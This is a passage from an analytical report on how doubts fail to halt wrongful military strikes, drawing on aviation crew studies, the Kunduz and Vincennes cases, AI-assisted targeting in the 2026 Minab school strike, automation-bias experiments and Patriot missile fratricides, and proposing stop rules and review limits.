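These failures need different remedies, and more than one occurred in each attack.

| What went wrong | Examples | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody formed the doubt | The gunship crew did not suspect a hospital, and the petty officer did not see that the airliner was climbing | Loading the no-strike list before take-off, and having a second person read the altitude |
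| The speaker or a colleague softened it | "Possible children", and a request to be sure of the compound | A fixed word, followed by the fact behind the doubt |
| It reached somebody who could not act, or would not | Analysts typed to a coordinator, and a camera operator spoke to a navigator | A direct voice channel, and a duty to pass a stop call on unchanged |
| Somebody explained it away | Children became teenagers, and a covered gate became an arch | An answer from a person who can see or measure the thing in question |

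Encouraging people to speak up addresses only part of the problem. Nobody on the gunship could have said that the building was a hospital, because nobody aboard knew. In the Kabul strike, the crew did not notice the child on its screen. Such cases call for better information or someone whose job is to look.

Improving a single step may help less than expected. Suppose someone has to form a doubt, state it plainly, get it to a person who can halt the attack, and persuade that person. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, regardless of the others, all four succeed 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Training that raises the success rate for speaking plainly to 90% increases the overall rate only to 31%.

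Stop authority removes steps instead of improving them. If anyone on the channel can call "abort" and the crew always obeys, someone only has to have a doubt and call a stop. With the same invented figures, this works 49% of the time. But if people are half as willing to halt an attack as to mention a worry, the success rate falls back to about 24% and the gain disappears.

Kunduz suggests this reluctance is real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual already let anyone call an abort. The camera operator had a good reason to call one and more than half an hour to do it, but he asked for confirmation instead. He may have thought the answer he got was good enough. Even so, written permission to stop an attack does not ensure that people will use it.

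### What airline crews do with their doubts

Airlines have studied this reluctance for longer than armed forces have, and with better evidence, because accident investigators can usually recover the cockpit conversation. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published a study of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It identified 302 errors, and in 31 of the accidents a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake.

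The captain was flying the aircraft in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. This is probably because captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct their boss. Among the accidents for which the Board had the information, 73% happened on the crew's first day together and 44% on their first flight together.

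The Board studied only accidents, so its figures leave out flights on which somebody spoke up and prevented one. It also combined failures to notice with failures to speak, which need different remedies. The figures for new crews come from fewer than half of the accidents, and nobody can calculate how much pairing strangers raised the risk without knowing how often airlines did it. The pattern is still a warning for targeting crews, which often consist of people who have never met. Hickman found that the gunship's unit trained its members individually and put crews together shortly before deployment.

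For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 captains, first officers, pursers and flight attendants at one European airline about situations in which speaking up had mattered for safety. The staff reported speaking up only about half the time. Pursers, who lead the cabin crew, and first officers stayed silent most often, and captains least often. The main reasons for staying silent were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressure such as lack of time.

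People may misremember such episodes or describe their own conduct too favorably, and other airlines may differ. The survey also cannot show how many of the doubts were correct. But the silence was worst among people just below the captain, which matters because a junior's warning often has to pass through them. The navigator on the gunship and the coordinator in the drone crew held such posts.

### Training crews to speak and to listen

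The main remedy in aviation is crew resource management, which trains crews to use everyone's information, share work, speak up and respond well when others do. It grew out of accidents such as the 1978 crash in Portland, Oregon, which killed ten people. A United Airlines crew had become absorbed in a landing gear problem and run out of fuel. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. NASA held a workshop on such failures the next year, and airlines began to train whole crews, including captains.

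In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training. Trainees generally liked it, and their attitudes and their behaviour in simulators usually improved. The reviewers could not establish whether the training prevented accidents. Airline crashes are so rare that a study would need a huge number of flights to detect a difference, and aircraft, air traffic control and warning systems have improved over the same years, which makes the training's effect hard to isolate.

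Surgery offers a better test of outcomes because deaths are more common. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals that had adopted similar team training with 34 that had not yet adopted it. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. This is encouraging, but speaking up may explain only some of the difference, because hospitals were not randomly assigned and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists.

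The evidence supports using crew resource management training to change how targeting crews behave, but its effect on wrong attacks is unknown. The US Air Force already required the training for its aircrew before Kunduz, so it does not prevent every such failure. The training also has to include the right people, because a gunship crew that practises without a ground controller will not learn what happens when the person answering on the radio cannot see the target.

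### Fixed phrases and a second challenge

Pilots often soften a correction when they speak to a superior. The researchers Fischer and Orasanu gave airline pilots written scenarios and asked what they would say to correct a crewmate. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to hint. A hint about bad weather on the radar leaves the captain to work out that the first officer wants to turn.

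A fixed phrase removes some of this choice. Hospitals teach staff to move from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" and then to "this is a safety issue", so that colleagues recognise the last phrase as a demand to stop. On the gunship, the camera operator could have said, "Stop. The coordinates now lead to a different compound." This is shorter than what he said, and it includes the fact that never reached the controller. "Copy" would also have been an obviously inadequate reply to it.

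There is little evidence that particular phrases prevent harm. They probably help most when everyone has agreed in advance what must happen when someone says them, so that the listener does not have to judge how worried the speaker sounds.

Airlines also use a two-challenge rule. If the pilot flying makes a dangerous deviation and does not respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot assumes incapacitation and takes control. The rule gives the junior pilot a respectable reason to act, because taking over no longer implies that the captain is incompetent. Harper and colleagues showed the need for it in 1971, when they had captains in a simulator quietly feign incapacitation during the approach. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over in time.

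The evidence that training helps people speak up is mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists during simulated operations, and the trainees then challenged senior doctors more effectively. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists, Raemer and colleagues (2016) found that a short course on speaking up made no detectable difference. Experienced people may need repeated practice with their own colleagues, or the habit of staying silent may be harder to change than the trainers hoped.

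In a targeting crew, a second challenge should give the challenger only the power to halt the attack. An analyst whose first question gets no adequate answer could repeat it, and the attack would then stop automatically until somebody answered. This suits doubts that arise well before release, but it would be dangerous as the only way to stop an attack, because two challenges and a pause for each reply could use up the seconds in which a stop still works. Once the aircraft begins its final run, any one person must be able to stop the attack with a single word.

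The rule should also define an adequate answer. The gunship crew was satisfied with the reply to its question about the compound, so it might never have made a second challenge. The answer should address the fact that caused the doubt, which "Copy" does not do. It should also come from someone who can check that fact independently, so confirmation from a controller who cannot see the building is not enough.

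### Protection from reprisal

Bienefeld and Grote found that fear of punishment was one of the main reasons for silence, and a junior analyst has more to fear than an airline purser. The person who wanted the attack may write the analyst's next appraisal. If the stop turns out to be a mistake, everyone will know who let the target escape, while an analyst who stayed silent before a wrong attack may never attract attention.

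Aviation's best-known protection covers reports made afterwards. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People have submitted a very large number of reports, which suggests that they trust the system. Airlines have learned about hazards from these reports, but the protection does little for a first officer who contradicts a captain in flight.

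American military law has a similar gap. It forbids retaliation against service members who report wrongdoing to an inspector general, to Congress or up the chain of command. But a sensor operator who calls "abort" because the pickup truck on the screen may be the wrong one is not reporting wrongdoing. A stop rule therefore needs its own promise that nobody will be penalized for a stop made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken. Someone outside the caller's chain of command should review the stop. If one person repeatedly stops sound attacks, the force can retrain that person or move them to other work, as it would for any other weak skill.

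The best-documented military example comes from aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), who spent time aboard American carriers, found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so when something was wrong. Others might later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they would not punish a mistaken stop, and they often praised a correct one in public. The study shows that a navy can promise not to punish mistaken stops and keep that promise. Because it covered well-run ships and had no comparison group, it cannot establish how much this protection added to safety.

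A written promise cannot prevent colleagues from resenting the person who stopped their attack. The commander's response to the first false stop probably matters more, because everybody will be watching. If he thanks the caller, deals with the question and restarts the attack, the crew learns that a stop is an ordinary event.

Punishing people after a wrong attack is a poor substitute for stopping it. After Kunduz, the American commander in Afghanistan had the conduct of 16 people reviewed for possible discipline. After the Vincennes attack, the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, and the Secretary of Defense directed that an officer's administrative censure be withdrawn, according to the memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Discipline may make the next commander more careful, but it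 does little for a subordinate who is afraid of the current one.

### Does easy stopping undermine command?

Many officers would object that an armed force cannot work if anyone can interrupt an order. The commander knows the plan and answers for the result. Soldiers elsewhere may depend on the attack happening on time, and a subordinate who sees only part of the battle could ruin the attack. If people think they can object to every order, they may hesitate over orders that have nothing to do with targeting. Commanders might also overcompensate by approving weaker attacks.

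Aircraft carriers are strict hierarchies, yet a sailor can halt flight operations without gaining any power to run them. The captain has decided in advance that certain interruptions serve the ship, so the sailor is carrying out the captain's wishes. Stopping has drawbacks there too, because an aircraft that cannot land keeps burning fuel. A targeting crew can work the same way if the person who calls a stop can halt the attack but has no control over restarting it.

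Crowe's defence of Captain Rogers can also be used to argue for stop authority. Crowe rightly wrote that a captain in combat cannot check every piece of data and must rely on his team. The captain's decision can therefore only be as good as what the team is willing to tell him. Nobody in the room told Rogers plainly that the aircraft was climbing. There is some reason to think he would have listened, because he had held his fire at 20 miles when one piece of evidence was missing.

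The objection is much stronger when a halt could be fatal. The aircraft was approaching the Vincennes at five or six miles a minute. If it had been an F-14 on an attack run, a sailor who stopped the missiles on a hunch could have left the ship undefended. In self-defence against a fast attacker, a force could reasonably give its crew a weaker power than stop authority. Any member could call out a specific contradiction, such as "altitude increasing", and the captain would have to hear it before firing. The captain could then fire at once, so a frightened captain could still dismiss the warning.

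The crews at Uruzgan and Kunduz had far more time. The drone crew had about three hours after the first report of a child, and the gunship crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. The commanders in both cases believed they were protecting soldiers, so a halt would have seemed risky to them. But reading back one set of coordinates would have taken less time than the gunship crew spent discussing the gate.

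## When software proposes the target

The gunship crew at Kunduz could see the building it was about to fire on, and the camera operator had evidence on his screen that it was the wrong one. A crew that receives its targets from a decision-support system may have only a point on a map, a label and a place in a ranking. Every member may still be free to call "abort", but they will rarely have a reason to if they know only what the software shows them.

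### What the software takes over

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts review huge amounts of drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described the display to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map covered in white dots. Each dot lists its coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

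The system builds a target list by first merging more than 150 kinds of data, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Image-recognition models mark objects in the pictures. According to Airwars, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said such models had helped it find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The system then compares its findings with military databases and public sources, proposes targets and matches each with a weapon, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). It can also suggest which targets to hit first, and it helps assess the damage after the strike.

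In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters fairly little to a reviewer, because in both accounts the list arrives already assembled and ranked.

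Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. But the software takes over some of the tasks they used to do beforehand, and each of those tasks gave somebody a reason to look closely.

| Task | Who traditionally did it | What the software does | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Intelligence analysts | Merges many feeds into one picture | Knowledge of which source is old or weak |
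| Detecting | Imagery specialists | Marks objects in images | A glance at the rest of the picture, such as a playground |
| Ranking | Planning staff | Suggests an order of priority | A discussion of why the target is on the list |
| Matching a weapon | "Weaponeers", who choose munitions | Suggests a munition | Another person who has studied the building and its neighbours |
| Approving | Commander, advised by a lawyer | Presents the finished proposal | Time to ask questions |

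Software replaces some of these people altogether. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated that about 20 people using Maven could do the work of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work, but any of them who noticed something odd could have mentioned it.

Other people are still involved but have less time. For example, a lawyer who once had an afternoon to review a handful of targets now has a queue of them. The people who launch the weapon may have only the software's output. The crew of a ship firing a cruise missile works from coordinates and normally never sees the target building.

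Military Times retells a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. Nick Ellison, an army squad leader, caught the eye of one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A data feed would probably have recorded two armed men shooting near an American patrol.

It is hard to judge from outside how well the software performs. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The current models may be much better. The figures also concern recognising objects in images, which is a different problem from knowing whether a building still serves its old purpose.

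### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. An article in War on the Rocks calculates that this allows roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the arithmetic is correct, but the figure assumes that one team reviews every target on the day of the strikes. Ten teams working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target.

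Neither figure is the time anyone actually spent on a target. The 1,000 were targets hit, and staff can approve a fixed target well before a war starts. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said reviewers would normally look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The time for each target therefore depends on how many teams there are and how early they start.

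| Time available to review 1,000 targets | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 48 hours | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |
| One week | 10 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |

The pace later slowed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, ten teams would have 42 minutes for each target. But reviewers probably had less warning of the later targets, because more of them would have been found during the fighting.

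The average time per target also doesn't show what happens when someone has a doubt. Suppose a team has 14 minutes per target and needs two hours to settle whether one building is still a barracks. It will finish seven targets behind. It can then hurry the next seven, approve them without review, or ask for a delay. After one such episode, the team may be more reluctant to question the next building.

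The opening target list was also the part of the campaign where haste was easiest to avoid, because the United States chose when to begin. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as acting quickly in combat, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. There may have been good reasons for the date, such as surprise, but another week would have given ten review teams more than an hour and a half for each target.

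### The school in Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. UN and Iranian officials have put the death toll at 168 or more.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

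American intelligence still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a software tool that had no link to the main target database, MIDB. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder reports that MIDB's replacement is years late, and that other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

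Targeting officials reportedly used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This seems inconsistent with the commercial pictures, because an image from 2019 should have included the wall and the pitch. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school and nobody recognised them.

Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why those people expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

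Several human checks were missing or uncertain too. The Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm after the 2021 Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of them. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and none of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. At half an hour per target and 12 hours a day, one specialist would need about six weeks to review 1,000 targets, while ten would need just over four days. Current and former officials cited in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure that a review of the Minab site would have raised the question.

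The role of AI remains disputed. In March, Albergotti quoted sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. They argued that software would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Officials who later described the investigation listed reliance on AI among the causes. The two accounts are compatible, because some people let the record go out of date and others then relied on software to catch the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

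Responsibility is also still contested. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching indiscriminate attacks", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, telling Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if it was, that would not make the school itself a lawful target. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and in October officials intended to hold them until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The account of what went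 wrong inside Central Command therefore rests mainly on unnamed officials.

If that account is right, a better stop rule on the day would have made little difference, even if it had let everyone from the planners to the ship's crew halt the attack with one word. The planner saw a Guard Corps facility high on the list, the lawyer saw a military objective, and the crew saw coordinates. They all relied on the same database entry, so this was a common-cause error. The one person known to have noticed the change had done so seven years earlier and had no way to raise a doubt with them.

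### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested it in two experiments in which more than 500 people made simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants watched a quick series of aerial photographs marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, and heard a robot agree or disagree before making a final choice. Beforehand, the researchers told participants that the robot could be wrong, showed them pictures of children and of the aftermath of drone strikes, and urged them to treat the task as real.

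The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted people's initial judgement, they reversed that judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% afterwards.

The participants were ordinary volunteers who had seen each picture for less than a second, so they had good reason to doubt their memory. An imagery analyst who can study a building for ten minutes may be harder to sway. But the analyst has probably seen the software be right hundreds of times, and the volunteers had no such reason to trust the robot.

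Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The study did not assign people their level of knowledge, so something else about them could explain the pattern. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about short courses that familiarise staff with a system without teaching them how it fails.

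Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Experienced readers were misled less often than inexperienced ones, but they were still misled. The most experienced readers gave the right answer 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

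These experiments measure how people respond to a wrong recommendation when they have their own evidence to compare it with. The Minab reviewers seem to have had hardly any. They reportedly assumed that the machine had done a check that it had not done, much as people in the chemical plant experiment checked less when they thought a crewmate was monitoring too. Staff would need a plain list of what Maven does not check, because teaching them to be sceptical of its recommendations would not correct that assumption.

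### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of these systems argue that software can look at far more than any analyst can, leaving people free to concentrate on the hard cases. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made part of this case on 16 September 2026 to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. According to Military Times, he said AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. At Minab, somebody needed to compare an old image with a new one.

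Another field offers good evidence for the argument. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists with AI support detected about a fifth more cancers while doing 44% less reading. But hospitals can tell whether the software works because later tests show which suspicious scans were cancer, while targeting staff may never learn what was inside a building. Feldstein asked the commission how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in May that funding for its civilian-harm data platform had ended.

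Critics think that approval becomes a formality. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. In a remark that Fortune reprinted, Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, said the machine's recommendations come in some ways quicker than "the speed of thought".

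The most detailed allegation concerns Israel's army. In 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner site Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the report, staff mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account.

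Both sides could be right about the same software, because the outcome depends on how a force uses the time saved. Suppose a staff has 600 working hours before a campaign. Preparing each target takes two hours and checking it takes one, so the staff can prepare and check 200 targets. Software then cuts preparation to five minutes per target.

| How the staff uses the software | Targets | Time to check each |
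|---|---|---|
| No software | 200 | 1 hour |
| Keeps the list the same length | 200 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| Keeps the check the same length | about 550 | 1 hour |
| Goes for volume | 1,000 | 31 minutes |

Suppose also that 2% of proposals are wrong, and that a one-hour check catches 60% of those while a half-hour check catches 40%. Without the software, between one and two wrong attacks would go ahead on average. With the software's 1,000 targets and the half-hour check, 12 would. The number of wrong attacks would therefore rise by a factor of seven or eight, although the list is only five times as long.

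Before the Iran campaign, Maven had shortened much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The force using it also struck 1,000 targets in a day and cut its civilian-harm reviewers. The information public so far fits the critics' account of that campaign better than the supporters', although the supporters may be right about what the same tools could do.

### Making the review count

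The simplest remedy is to show reviewers where a recommendation comes from. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that staff should see which data, rules and model version shaped an output, and should be able to reject it without disrupting the workflow. Nobody has tested the design. For Minab, it might have been enough to show reviewers the date of the newest image and the date a person last confirmed what the building was.

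Longer explanations may do harm. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Reading them also takes up some of the time the software was meant to save. A confidence score can also mislead when the source data are wrong. If several feeds had all copied the same old entry, they would appear to agree, and the system could show high confidence that the school was a naval facility.

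Another remedy is to make analysts write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar methods with 199 people making decisions about food. People using these methods accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants also tended to dislike the methods that worked best, so a busy staff would probably look for ways around them.

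Having the analyst judge first is not enough by itself. Most people in Holbrook's experiments gave way to the robot even though they had already committed themselves to an answer. The system therefore needs to give the first judgement some effect. It could lock that judgement so that the analyst cannot quietly change it and, whenever it differs from the software's, put the target on hold until a third person has looked.

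Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 20 of them are wrong. An analyst who catches 60% of the wrong ones and objects to 10% of the sound ones would dispute about 110 proposals. At two hours each, settling these disputes would take 220 team-hours, almost all the time ten teams have in a day. A force that wants this second look and 1,000 targets a day needs more people or an earlier start.

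A limit on tempo makes that choice explicit. The commander would decide how long a proper check takes, count the qualified reviewers, and approve only as many targets as they can handle. In the example above, requiring an hour for each check would allow about 550 targets. A minimum time per target would be easy to evade if used alone, because a tired reviewer can let the time pass without checking anything. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes a computer model with a similar limit, which slows the flow of tasks when the human's mental workload passes a threshold. The model uses assumed values, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it would work on real staff.

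Commanders will object that the enemy observes no such limit. They are right about a missile launcher that is about to fire, where a fixed hour of review could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The rule should therefore exempt immediate threats. It should cover buildings that have been on a target list for years, and whoever wants to strike one should have to explain why the strike cannot wait another day.

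Reviewers also need to be able to reject a recommendation without being punished, and the design of the screen matters as much as a promise not to punish them. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, the software discourages objections. A fairer screen would ask for one sentence either way, so that anyone who approves a target has to record what they checked. Supervisors who count targets processed per shift will undo much of the benefit, because the reviewer who approves everything will have the best figures.

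Target lists need a stop rule of their own. The analyst who spotted the changes at Minab in 2019 needed a way to suspend the entry, so that every system using it would treat the site as unconfirmed until somebody had looked again. At that point there was no aircraft to turn round and no infantry waiting for support, so a mistaken suspension would have done almost no harm. But unresolved suspensions could pile up, and planners who find half their list suspended on the eve of a war will be tempted to lift them all at once. A force would therefore have to work through the suspensions in peacetime and record who lifted each one and on what evidence.

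Since Minab, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a human reviewer. These checks seem worthwhile because they bring in information that the old database lacks. But Central Command's staff reportedly trusted Maven to find stale data before it had any function for doing so, and they will trust it more now that it does. The force needs to tell them which errors the new checks miss, such as a school that appears on no public map.

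## When the weapon engages and a person can only intervene

A supervised weapon fires unless the person watching it intervenes. By contrast, a planner who accepts a target from Maven's list still has to act before anyone attacks it.

In a drone strike, the missile stays on the aircraft unless the controller gives clearance and the pilot squeezes the trigger, so a distracted crew or a dead radio usually prevents a shot. Under supervised automatic fire, the weapon shoots unless someone intervenes, so the same failures leave the force unable to stop it.

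Suppose a supervisor fails to respond to one alert in ten. A weapon that needs consent to fire will let through one in ten of the real threats. A weapon that fires unless somebody objects will engage every real threat, but it will also fire at one in ten of the friendly aircraft it has mistaken for threats. Which failure is worse depends on how many threats and how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

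### Consent, veto and limits set in advance

A force can divide the decision between person and weapon in three main ways.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Latest stop time, without a post-launch abort | If the link to the supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before each engagement | The weapon holds fire | The moment before launch | The weapon cannot fire |
| Timed veto | The weapon fires when the window closes | The end of the window | The weapon fires and nobody can stop it |
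| Limits set in advance, with no later contact | The weapon fires at whatever fits the limits | The moment somebody activates it | Nothing changes |

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. Under the third arrangement, a commander might confine a weapon to enemy radars in one valley for the next hour and then have no further contact with it, so the commander's judgement can be no better than the forecast of what will enter the valley during that hour.

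Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on warships, the Patriot air defence system on land, and loitering munitions like the Harpy, which circle over an area in search of a target. Patriot offers the best evidence on how well people supervise these weapons, because it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and investigators studied both cases.

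### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting a computer fight that battle was reasonable, since almost anything at that height would have been a warhead. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are often ambiguous. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

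That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to direct each engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was very pleased with the results. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. Over the next decade the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

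Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. Operators had few "decision leverage points", his term for points in the process where a person can change what the system does next. An operator could watch the whole engagement, but the only useful thing they could do was stop it.

### The RAF Tornado, 22 March 2003

Shortly before three in the morning local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun descending towards its base when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

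The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system identified such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

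An electronic reply from the Tornado would still have prevented the attack. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded challenge to show that they are friendly. Ground staff had checked this aircraft's encrypted reply before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Crews had a procedure to follow if their aircraft could not reply, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault.

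The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to impact, but that includes the interceptor's flight, so the two figures probably measure different things. Stopping the engagement within that minute would not have required anyone to identify the aircraft. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

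But the crew had no way of knowing that. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline.

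It isn't clear whether the missile fired because no one stopped it or because the crew approved the launch. In the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but according to the MIT slides, both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. If the crew did consent, the case is also a warning about relying on consent, because a person who has learned to approve within a minute whatever the screen shows adds little protection.

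### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before it fired again. Hawley describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was a clever improvisation because, without any change to the software, the system would again hold fire if nobody acted.

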